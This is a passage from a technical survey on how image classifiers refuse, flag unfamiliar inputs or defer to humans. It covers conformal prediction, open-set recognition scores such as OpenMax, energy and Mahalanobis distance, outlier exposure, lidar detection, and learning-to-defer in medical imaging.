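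| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |

The error stayed below the target in every row. On CIFAR-10, where the network was about 93.5% accurate when it answered every image, a 1% target requires fairly few refusals. Out of 1,000 images, the system answers about 786 and gets 7 wrong, compared with about 65 if it answers them all. It would have classified roughly 57 of the 214 refused images incorrectly and the other 157 correctly. On the harder datasets, a 2% target means refusing about three-quarters of the images or more. Abstention therefore works best with a network that is already accurate.

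Even the CIFAR-10 result is well short of ideal. If confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a network with 93.5% accuracy could answer 93.5% of images without error. The real network answered 93.2% of images and got 3.8% of those wrong.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces this gap to five possible sources: inherently ambiguous images, too little network capacity for the task, confidence scores that rank the images badly, chance variation in a limited sample, and slack from the implementation or from a shift in the data. Making the probabilities more accurate doesn't close the gap if the order of the inputs stays the same. Such a correction can lower an overconfident score from 99% to 90%, but a wrong answer that ranked above a right one will still rank above it.

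Experiments in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) support this. Temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but did not narrow the gap. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, improved the ranking. But more elaborate measures of confidence don't always help. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, its error rate was more than 20%, compared with 10% for plain softmax confidence.

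### Answering with a set of labels

Conformal prediction is a compromise between giving one label and giving none. The system returns a set of labels, which grows when the network is unsure, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to do this with any trained classifier and a few hundred fresh labelled images, called calibration images.

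Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the target is 90%. For each image, the developer computes a score, 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct label, so that a bad mistake gets a high score. The developer then takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.6, the system will include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6 = 40%. A clear stop sign gets the set {stop}. The half-hidden sign, with 52% for stop and 47% for yield, gets {stop, yield}, and a planner could slow down for either.

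If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. With n calibration images and no tied scores, the chance is between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n + 1).

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. A bad network will still meet the guarantee, but its prediction sets will be too large to be useful.

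The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together. A system that acts only on single-label sets and treats the others as refusals can have an error rate much higher than 10%. Suppose that out of 100 images, 60 get two labels, always including the right one, and 40 get a single label, which is wrong for 10 of them. The sets contain the right label 90% of the time, but a quarter of the single labels are wrong. For a system that needs one label to act on, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is the more relevant guarantee.

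Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the overall guarantee can hold even if every error is in the same group of patients. They suggest calibrating each group or class separately. In a cancer test, for example, the 95% guarantee can then hold both for patients with cancer and for those without it. This requires enough calibration images of each.

### Refusal in eye clinics

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, shows how refusal works in ordinary medical care. IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina in primary care offices and gives a result without a specialist reading them. It can also report that the image quality is too low. The operator can then take new photographs, if necessary after widening the patient's pupils with eye drops, and refer the patient to a specialist if the new photographs are also inadequate.

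*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the system's main trial. Among patients whose images human graders could assess, the system gave a result for 96.1%. It detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Coverage was high partly because photographs could be retaken. A driving system can also take another image, but it has much less time.

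Google's system for the same disease refused far more often in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) covers its use in 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many of the clinics had no properly darkened room for taking photographs. Some patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean taking time off work. Nurses were frustrated because they could read some of the rejected images themselves and saw no sign of disease.

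In Chow's rule, c was high for these patients, so a threshold set without considering their journeys could easily be too strict. The team later changed the procedure so that specialists would review rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere.

The clinics' systems refused images that failed a quality check, whereas Chow's rule refuses those on which the network's confidence is low. The quality check tests for known faults such as blur and poor lighting regardless of confidence, so it can catch some changed conditions that a softmax threshold would miss. But a sharp photograph of an eye disease outside the system's labels can pass the check, and the system will then give a result that doesn't cover that disease.

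### What a high threshold lets through

A confidence threshold cannot catch an error that the network makes with high confidence. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) tried to catch such errors on German traffic signs by training a second network to recognise images that the first one handles badly. They ran the first network on images it had not been trained on and calculated its loss for each, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. A confident mistake leaves little probability for the correct label, which produces a large loss. They marked every image whose loss exceeded 0.005, equivalent to a probability below about 99.5% for the correct label, and trained the second network to predict those marks from the image alone.

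They compared this monitor with a plain 80% softmax threshold on 12,630 test images from 43 classes of sign:

| | No refusals | Softmax threshold | Loss-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0% | 14.8% | 44.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all images | 9.5% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answered images | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

Scholz and colleagues report errors as a share of all images, and by that measure the monitor does slightly better than the threshold. The last row, calculated from their figures, shows that a label from the monitored system was more likely to be wrong, even though that system refused three times as many signs. The monitor caught some errors above 80% confidence, which the threshold by definition could not. The monitor also rejected every image from three rare classes of sign, so a car using it would never read those signs.

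Better training may help more here than either kind of refusal. The base network was small, and Scholz and colleagues cite other work in which an enhanced version of the same design, with better image preparation, had an error rate below 1%.

All the test images were signs from the 43 known classes. The monitor was trained on examples of the first network's mistakes, but a developer has no such examples for objects that nobody thought to photograph.

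The mattress, with a softmax confidence of 98.9% for "stop", passes every test in this section that relies on the classifier's probabilities. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 accepts the label because the expected loss from answering is only 0.011. A threshold from Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accepts it too, unless the threshold is above 98.9%. The conformal system returns {stop}, the same set it returns for a real stop sign. Setting c = 0.01 would raise the threshold to 99% and narrowly exclude this mattress, but if its logit for "stop" were 6.2 instead of 6.0, its confidence would be 99.1% and it would pass again.

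None of this contradicts the proofs, because they cover images from the same source as the calibration data, and the mattress does not come from that source. How much this matters depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur and what fraction of them pass the confidence threshold, and the developer can't calculate the effect in advance without knowing both. Suppose a system answers on 80% of familiar images and gets 1% of those answers wrong. If one image in a hundred is of a novel class and half of those pass the threshold, the error rate among all its answers rises to about 1.6%, because every label for a novel class is wrong.

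Reweighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee after some changes in the inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a developer who calibrates a system for MRI scans on equal numbers of infants and adults, then uses it on patients of whom only 5% are infants. Giving each infant's score a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9 restores the guarantee. This works because the calibration data include plenty of adults and the developer knows the new proportions. Reweighting can't restore the guarantee for a kind of object missing from the calibration data, such as a mattress when the data contain only road signs.

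They also adapt conformal prediction to flag outliers directly, but the guarantee then limits only false alarms on familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs the method catches depends entirely on the score, so other researchers design scores specifically to detect novelty.

Abstention can also fail on familiar objects when conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* includes a cancer-detection test on images from a hospital system that did not supply the training data. Across its experiments, abstention fell further short of the ideal as conditions changed more, because confidence no longer separated easy images from hard ones. The paper describes these classifiers as "over-confidently wrong" and recommends adding a safeguard that detects such changes.

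Khokhar and colleagues measured the same weakness in more recent designs. They tested them on photographs of flowers, food and facial expressions, about a fifth of which they had altered, for example by rotating them, changing their colours or adding noise. With an 80% confidence threshold, a convolutional network called DenseNet121 refused 32.7% of all images on average and mislabelled 5.1%, which is 7.6% of those it answered. When tested only on the altered images, it refused 90% of the faces but only 32% of the flowers and 26% of the food. These refusal rates don't show how many errors got through, because some of the altered images it accepted may have been easy to label correctly. Rotating a picture of a flower, for example, doesn't change its correct label.

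They report much better results for a separate network that checks each image before classification, which refused 83% to 99% of the altered images. But they also report that it refused only 3.2% of the full test sets. These results are hard to reconcile, because if a fifth of the test images were altered, it should have refused at least 16% of all the test images.

Dietterich's lecture course treats rejection and prediction sets as methods for a "closed world", where every input belongs to a known class, and covers novel classes in a separate lecture on the "open world". In a closed world, a developer can choose an error rate and keep to it by refusing enough inputs. On a road, a sign classifier may also meet objects outside its known classes, such as a mattress, so the developer needs a way to detect them.

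## The case for open-set recognition: teach the network to say "none of these"

A confidence threshold accepts the mattress because an image can look far more like a stop sign than a yield sign even if it contains no sign. Supporters of open-set recognition therefore want the system to test separately for novelty and be able to answer "none of these".

Bendale and Boult argued in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) that a threshold on the output probabilities rejects uncertain predictions, which is not the same as rejecting unknown classes. In their view, only a small fraction of unknown images produce low probabilities for every label.

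A separate test can also preserve coverage, because a softmax threshold high enough to exclude the mattress would make the system refuse many ordinary signs. And the car can react differently to doubt and novelty, slowing down for a sign it cannot read but steering around or stopping for an unknown object in the lane.

Researchers usually test open-set recognition by splitting the classes in a standard image dataset. For example, *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detection methods, trains a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and uses the other four as unknowns.

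### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), turned the idea into a mathematical problem. They called the region far from all training examples open space, and the danger of assigning a known label there open-space risk. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier recognises a given class and 0 elsewhere. The risk is then

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

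where O is the open space and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. In other words, it is the share of the class's territory that lies far from any evidence for the class.

Suppose that one feature measures redness on a scale from 0 to 100, and that all the stop signs in the training set fall between 5 and 10. A classifier that says "stop" for everything above 5 covers 95 units. Of these, 90 are open space, outside the range of the training signs, so its open-space risk is 90/95, or about 0.95. A classifier that says "stop" only between 4 and 11 covers 7 units, of which 2 are open, for a risk of about 0.29. Both classify every stop sign in the training set correctly, so we can't choose between them by accuracy on those signs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore ask for a classifier that keeps the sum of its training error and its open-space risk low.

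A softmax classifier resembles the wider of these, because raising the top logit always raises the top probability, however far the input is from the training data. But the definition doesn't specify how to measure "far", or in what space. Pixel space is a poor choice, because moving a sign slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Bendale and Boult instead measured distance between the network's outputs.

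### OpenMax, step by step

Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax layer of a network that is already trained. It uses the whole list of logits as a description of the image. The mattress has logits of 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for stop, yield and speed limit. Suppose that the average stop sign has logits of 11.0, 6.0 and 5.5. Softmax gives both of them 98.9% for "stop". OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives one mean per class.
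2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances (the top 20 in Bendale and Boult's experiments). For a new image at distance d from the mean, the curve gives a probability W(d) that the image is an outlier for that class.
4. Take the α labels with the highest logits and shrink them. The label in place i keeps a fraction 1 − ((α − i)/α) × W(d) of its logit, so the leading label can lose the most.
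5. Add up everything removed, use the total as the logit of a new label, "unknown", and apply softmax to the enlarged list.

The Weibull curve has the form

W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. Fitting only the largest distances makes sense because the question is how far out a real stop sign can lie, and typical stop signs give little information about that.

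The mattress lies √(5² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 8.7 from the stop-sign mean. Suppose W is 0.99 at this distance and 1 for "yield", and α is 3. The "stop" logit keeps 34% of its value and falls to 2.04. The "yield" logit falls to 0.67, and the "speed limit" logit stays at 0.5. The removed amounts, 3.96 and 0.33, add up to a logit of 4.29 for "unknown". After softmax, the probabilities are 87% for "unknown" and 9% for "stop". An average stop sign lies at distance 0 from the stop-sign mean, so its "stop" logit is not reduced and its "stop" probability is still 99.5%.

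Bendale and Boult use all the logits because related classes tend to respond together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high scores for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An unrelated object may match the top score without matching the rest of this pattern. Their example is a "fooling" image, an artificial pattern designed to be classified as a baseball. Softmax gave it a probability of 1.0 for "baseball", while OpenMax gave it 0.00.

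They tested the method on 50,000 images from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 15,000 photographs of other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Almost a fifth of the test images were artificial patterns, so we can't tell from the total how much of the gain came from photographs of unknown objects.

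Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open-space risk, measured in logit space. An unfamiliar object whose logits fall close to the stop-sign mean is not in open space by this measure, so the proof does not cover it. They expected this from close relatives of known classes, such as a new species of shark, which is why OpenMax also keeps an ordinary confidence threshold.

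### Scores from logits

OpenMax produces a new set of probabilities, but most later methods compute a single OOD score and don't change the classifier's labels. The table lists the main ones, with signs chosen so that a higher score means a less familiar input. In the table, z is the list of features before the last layer, μₖ is the average feature list for class k, and S is a matrix describing how the features vary within classes.

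| Score | Formula | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − maxₖ pₖ | No label has a clear lead |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ ℓₖ | Little evidence for the best label |
| Energy | −ln Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) | Little evidence for all the labels together |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ √((z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)) | Far from every class average, allowing for normal variation |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from z to its nth closest training image | Few similar training images |
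| CORE | −(confidence + membership) | Little evidence, unusual leftover features, or both |

The maximum logit keeps the information that softmax discards. It is 11.0 for the average stop sign and 6.0 for the mattress, so a threshold can separate the two. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Open-Set Recognition* because images of unknown classes tend to produce smaller feature values overall, and therefore lower logits. The related familiarity hypothesis, from Dietterich and a co-author, is that networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

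Energy uses all the logits. For the mattress, the exponentials of the logits add up to 407.8, so its energy is −ln 407.8 = −6.01, while the average stop sign's is −11.01. Both energies are almost the same as the negative maximum logits, because the exponential makes the largest logit dominate the sum. With K labels, an input's energy and its negative maximum logit can differ by at most ln K, which is 1.1 for three labels and 6.9 for 1,000.

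Both scores are unreliable for a sun-bleached stop sign, which may give the network as little evidence for "stop" as the mattress does. A detector has to use the features themselves to distinguish the sign from the mattress.

### Distances between features

Suppose the road-sign network has three features, which respond to red areas, white lettering and quilted texture. The network has learned weights of 1, 0 and 0 for "stop", so the logit for this label equals the red value. The average stop sign has features (11, 6, 0), the sun-bleached sign (6, 6, 0) and the mattress (6, 1, 5).

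Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the nearest class average, but counts a deviation for less if the feature normally varies a lot. Suppose that the red value has a standard deviation of 2 among signs of the same class, because signs fade, while the other two features have standard deviations of 1 and all three vary independently. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by the square of its standard deviation:

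- sun-bleached sign: (−5/2)² + 0² + 0² = 6.25, a distance of 2.5
- mattress: (−5/2)² + (−5)² + 5² = 56.25, a distance of 7.5

The scores for the three images compare as follows, taking the sun-bleached sign's other two logits to be 3.5 and 3.0:

| Image | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stop sign | 98.9% | 11.0 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Sun-bleached stop sign | 88.3% | 6.0 | −6.12 | 2.5 |
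| Mattress | 98.9% | 6.0 | −6.01 | 7.5 |

Only the distance clearly separates the mattress from both signs. Softmax confidence is wrongly lower for the faded sign than for the mattress. The numbers are invented to show how such a case can arise. With other features, the logit scores could do better than the distance.

Mahalanobis distance describes each class by its average and a pattern of spread shared by all classes, which suits a class whose images form one compact cluster. A class such as "vehicle" may form several clusters, and their average may not resemble any vehicle. The nearest-neighbour score does not assume a single cluster because it compares an image with individual training images, but it has to store many of them and search through them for each new input.

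In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) start by observing that no existing score works best everywhere. In their tests, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.815 on a small convolutional network but 0.448, worse than chance, on a vision transformer. The transformer test compared inputs with only 1% of the training images, and using all of them raised the AUROC to 0.778.

They trace the inconsistency to the mixing of two signals. The logit for a label depends only on the part of z that points in the same direction as that label's weights, w:

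z∥ = ((z · w) / ‖w‖²) w

The remainder, z⊥ = z − z∥, has no effect on that logit, but Yang, Kim and Bahk found that it tends to point in a characteristic direction for each class. CORE therefore combines a confidence score and a membership score. The confidence score is the energy with its sign reversed. The membership score is the cosine of the angle between an image's remainder and the average direction for its predicted class, so 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle.

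The sun-bleached sign's remainder is (0, 6, 0), which points in exactly the direction of the average stop sign, so the cosine is 1. The mattress's remainder is (0, 1, 5), and its cosine is only 1/√26, or about 0.20. CORE puts confidence and membership on a common scale by subtracting each one's training average and dividing by its standard deviation, then adds them. If confidence averages 11 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and membership averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the strangeness scores are about 1 for the sun-bleached sign and 9 for the mattress.

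Either unusually low confidence or an unusual remainder can therefore mark an input as unfamiliar. Across five combinations of network and training set, CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849, the highest of the 17 scores compared, against 0.806 for energy and 0.792 for softmax confidence. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 59% of unfamiliar ones (its FPR@95). Yang, Kim and Bahk say that CORE works less well when unknown classes closely resemble known ones, because the remainders of both then point in similar directions.

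### Training with unfamiliar images

All of these scores can use a network as it is. Other methods change the training so that unfamiliar images stand out more.

Outlier exposure, which Dietterich developed with Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, adds a second collection of images showing things outside the known classes. On familiar images, the network learns the correct labels in the usual way. On the outliers, training pushes it to spread its probability evenly over all K labels. If x is a familiar image with label y and x′ is an outlier, training minimises the average of

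−ln p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′)

where λ sets how much the outliers count. If the mattress is one of the outliers and λ is 1, its contribution starts at 3.51, because two of its three probabilities are close to zero. It reaches its minimum of ln 3, or 1.10, when each probability is one third. The network still has no "unknown" label, but its softmax confidence should now be low for objects like the outliers. Hein and colleagues applied a similar penalty to noise images, whereas outlier exposure normally uses real pictures.

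A more direct approach is to add a "none" label and train the network to assign it to the outliers. Developers cannot collect pictures of every possible object, so the method relies on the network also assigning "none" to kinds of objects missing from its training data. It also gives no guarantee for inputs very far from the training data, where a known label's logit can grow faster than the "none" logit.

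Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, repair this weakness with a different formula for the extra logit:

ℓ_none = w · z² + b

Here z² means squaring each feature separately, and all the weights in w must be positive. The other logits grow at most in proportion to the features, but this one grows with their squares, so it eventually exceeds the others. In the earlier example of an input scaled by a factor α, the logit for "stop" was 0.6α − 1. Suppose the extra logit is 0.01α². At α = 10 it is 1, less than the 5 for "stop", but at α = 100 it is 100, more than the 59 for "stop".

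Rashid and colleagues compared their method, PreLoad, with the alternatives. The table gives FPR@95 for the networks they trained from scratch. The ordinary test result is an average over six collections of unfamiliar images, two of them noise, and the extreme test uses noise multiplied by 10,000.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-100, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
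| Standard | 51.1% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Plain "none" label | 5.7% | 27.5% | 20% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0% |

PreLoad works as promised on the extreme inputs, but a camera cannot produce them. On the ordinary test it does about as well as a plain "none" label, so most of the practical benefit seems to come from adding a label and training it on outliers. Rashid and colleagues add that layer normalisation, a step common in transformers that rescales the features, keeps the logits bounded, which prevents confidence from approaching 100% in this way.

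Some methods create their own unknowns when no suitable outliers are available. One uses a generator to make images that resemble the training data but belong to none of its classes. Another, adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL), learns a point for each class that represents everything unlike that class. An extended version, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated examples that lie equally far from all these points.

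### Rebuilding the image

Reconstruction methods don't require outliers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. If it is trained only on healthy brain scans, it should rebuild healthy tissue well and lesions badly. The OOD score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and a map of the differences also shows where the lesion is.

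*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several variations on this idea. For road scenes, Lis and colleagues use a segmentation network to label every pixel, then generate a new picture of the street from those labels alone. If the network has labelled a mattress as road, the new picture will show asphalt where the camera recorded a mattress, so comparing the two pictures can reveal the mistake even when the network was confident in its label.

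It also depends on good segmentation and good image generation. Poor segmentation produces differences everywhere, and a badly drawn car in the generated picture looks like an anomaly. Autoencoders can fail in the opposite way, by rebuilding abnormal things so well that the difference is small and the lesion or mattress gets a low anomaly score.

### Better classifiers as better detectors

Vaze and colleagues questioned whether open-set recognition needs special methods. They found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were generally better at detecting unknown ones, although one might expect a very close fit to the known classes to hurt detection. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and the AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95 across the standard small datasets and three training methods.

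The pattern also held, though less strongly, when they compared many network designs on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. Within the ResNet family of convolutional networks, it was at least 0.99 in both tests.

They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and slightly softened labels. The table shows its AUROC on two of the six standard tests, alongside that of ARPL+CS:

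| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, earlier published result | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| Softmax confidence, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS, earlier published result | 0.910 | 0.782 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 0.939 | 0.825 |

Most of the improvement came from the better training. With equally good training, the plain classifier and the specialised method performed almost equally well over the full set of tests. Earlier papers often did not report accuracy on known classes, so some of the gains attributed to new open-set methods may have come from better classification.

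If this holds generally, it strengthens the case for open-set recognition, because every advance in ordinary image recognition would also improve a system's ability to refuse. Vaze and colleagues argue from theory that, with unlimited data, the usual training method would produce probabilities that match the real chance of being right. More accurate networks should be closer to this ideal, so their low confidence should be a better warning. But the theory covers only images of known classes, and the evidence that it extends to new ones comes from the experiments.

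The same paper introduced harder tests that grade unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. For birds, the grading uses 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the less similar birds and 0.793 on the more similar ones. Vaze and colleagues warn that open-set methods are far from perfect and that no practical system should rely on them alone.

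Researchers had largely studied out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and open-set recognition separately, testing OOD detectors on images from other datasets and open-set methods on classes held out of training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tried both kinds of method on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one usually did well on the other. The maximum logit and energy were the most consistent scores.

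Wang and colleagues also found that more accurate networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images in small collections but worse in large ones, which limits the earlier claim about accuracy. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the maximum logit's average AUROC on six sets of unfamiliar images from 0.944 to 0.866. They suggest that blending labels reduces the size of the top logits, which is what this score measures. A developer therefore can't assume that a change that improves classification will also improve refusal.

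Outlier exposure raised average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.986 on the CIFAR-10 tests with images from other collections, but it lowered scores on larger tests with novel classes. There, ordinary training scored 0.841, while outlier exposure scored 0.808 with photographs of places as the outliers and 0.711 with a general photograph collection. The outliers used in training happened to resemble the unfamiliar test images in the CIFAR-10 tests but not in the larger ones. A car's network trained this way might recognise a mattress as unfamiliar if its outliers included other bedding and furniture, but do worse with a fallen ladder.

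Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure that treats changed conditions differently from novel classes. It counts accepting an image as a success if the network labels it correctly, and rejecting an unfamiliar image as a success if the network would have mislabeled it. A network gets no credit for rejecting a sun-bleached stop sign that it would have labeled correctly. Across all thresholds, softmax confidence averaged 0.661 on this measure and the maximum logit averaged 0.658, so the logit's advantage largely disappeared.

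### Boxes, pixels and laser points

The methods described so far give each image a single score, but an object detector needs a score for each box, and a segmentation network needs one for each pixel. Scoring pixels is difficult because a network's confidence is often low along the edges of ordinary things, such as where a pavement meets a road, which causes false alarms. Li and colleagues report that Rai and colleagues address this by scoring whole regions instead of individual pixels.

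Outlier exposure also works differently for road scenes, because an unfamiliar object such as a mattress has to appear within a street. Chan and colleagues cut objects out of general photographs, paste them into driving images and train the network to give uncertain predictions for those pixels. This retraining can shift the boundaries between the known classes, so a network trained to detect mattresses may get worse at telling pavements from roads. Liu and colleagues avoid this by freezing the original network and training only a small added module to detect unfamiliar objects.

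Unlike a camera, lidar records the surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points, so a mattress appears as a raised object whatever its colour, even in the dark. But the points become sparse at a distance, and nearer objects hide parts of those behind them, so a partly hidden car can look as unfamiliar as a mattress.

Unusual objects are also rare in lidar recordings. Huang and colleagues created test cases by inserting points from other recordings and a driving simulator into real scenes, then tried five detection methods, including softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance. Kösel and colleagues argue that inserted objects may differ from real ones in brightness or in how other objects hide them, and that a detector could learn to exploit these differences. They tested on real recordings but still trained their detector on artificial unknowns, which they made by resizing familiar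 objects.

Lidar can also help with objects that a camera-based detector would treat as background. Seppänen and colleagues first remove the points belonging to the ground and group the rest into clusters, so anything that stands up from the road becomes a candidate before the network classifies it. A small network then uses class probabilities and energy to decide which clusters are familiar. The system processed 76 frames a second on a modest graphics card, which is fast enough for a moving car. But it is designed to find road users, so it discards the unfamiliar clusters. To avoid the mattress, a car would have to keep those clusters and pass them to the planning software as obstacles.

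## The case for human deferral: pass hard inputs to a person

When a network marks an object as unknown, a person still has to work out what it is. Human deferral is most likely to work in medical imaging, where there is time to do this. A radiologist can spend several minutes on a scan, compare it with last year's or order another test, whereas a driver asked to take over a moving car may have only seconds.

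Even if a person is no better than the network overall, a system that sends each image to whichever of them handles it better can beat both, provided they make mistakes on different images. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), which used liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of scarring, while the network was better at recognising early scarring. A system that chose between them cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

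A person may also know something that the image doesn't show, such as the fact that the patient had an operation last year.

### When to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) pointed out that a network should not always defer to a person when its confidence is low, because the person may do worse. Suppose a network is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor who takes over is even worse at it. The network should then answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows some other disease very well, the network should defer on it even when fairly confident. The paper's alternative, "learning to defer", evaluates the network by the errors of the whole system, including the person's.

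Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write this system loss as

L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x is the image, y the correct label, h(x) the network's label and m the person's. The function r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the network answers. Each 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all images. The loss is therefore the share of images that end up with a wrong label, whether from the network or the person.

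For a single image, let p be the probability that the network's best label is right and q the probability that the person will be right. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the system should defer when

q ≥ p

Chow's rule compares 1 − p with a fixed penalty c. The new rule replaces c with the person's own chance of error, which varies from image to image. Madras and colleagues proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person's loss is constant. A hospital can also add a penalty t for using the person's time, and the system then defers only if q exceeds p by at least t.

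Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans of three types, and that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on each type:

| Type of scan | Number | Network correct | Radiologist correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 99% | 97% |
| Scars from an earlier operation | 200 | 80% | 95% |
| Very faint signs of disease | 100 | 70% | 60% |

The radiologist does well on the scarred patients because their records mention the operation. The expected number of errors depends on who reads what:

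| Policy | Scans the radiologist reads | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network reads everything | 0 | 77 |
| Radiologist reads everything | 1,000 | 71 |
| Defer below 75% confidence | 100 | 87 |
| Defer below 90% confidence | 300 | 57 |
| Defer when the radiologist is likelier to be right | 200 | 47 |

Deferring below 75% confidence is worse than not deferring, because it gives the radiologist only the faint scans. A 90% threshold helps, but it still defers the faint scans. The best policy defers the scarred scans and lets the network answer the faint ones, even though it is less confident about them. This policy makes ten fewer errors than the 90% threshold and needs a third less of the radiologist's time.

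### Learning the person's strengths

To apply the rule, the system needs an estimate of q. Mozannar and Sontag train it on examples that contain an image, the correct label and the person's own decision. They add a "defer" output to the network's softmax, and for each example they minimise

−ln s_y − 1(m = y) ln s_defer

where s_y is the softmax output for the correct label and s_defer is the output for "defer". The second term applies only to images that the person labelled correctly, so training raises the "defer" output for images of that kind. With ideal training, the best label's output would be p/(1 + q) and the "defer" output would be q/(1 + q), and the larger of p and q would always win. For a scarred scan in the example, the outputs are 0.80/1.95 = 41% for the best label and 0.95/1.95 = 49% for "defer". For a faint one they are 44% and 38%, so the network answers.

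A simpler method would train the classifier first, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can waste a network's limited capacity. They imagine two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate diseased from healthy cases with a straight line. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one.

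Real decisions by doctors are hard to collect, so Madras and colleagues tested their version of deferral with simulated decision-makers. Some were accurate, some were strongly biased against one group, and some were inconsistent. Deferral improved the system's accuracy or fairness even with the flawed ones, because the network learned to keep more of the cases those decision-makers handled badly.

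### Deferral with a locked network

Hospitals usually buy a diagnostic network that they are not allowed to retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system called CoDoC for this situation. It needs only the score that the network gives each image:

1. Collect past cases for which the network's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis are all available.
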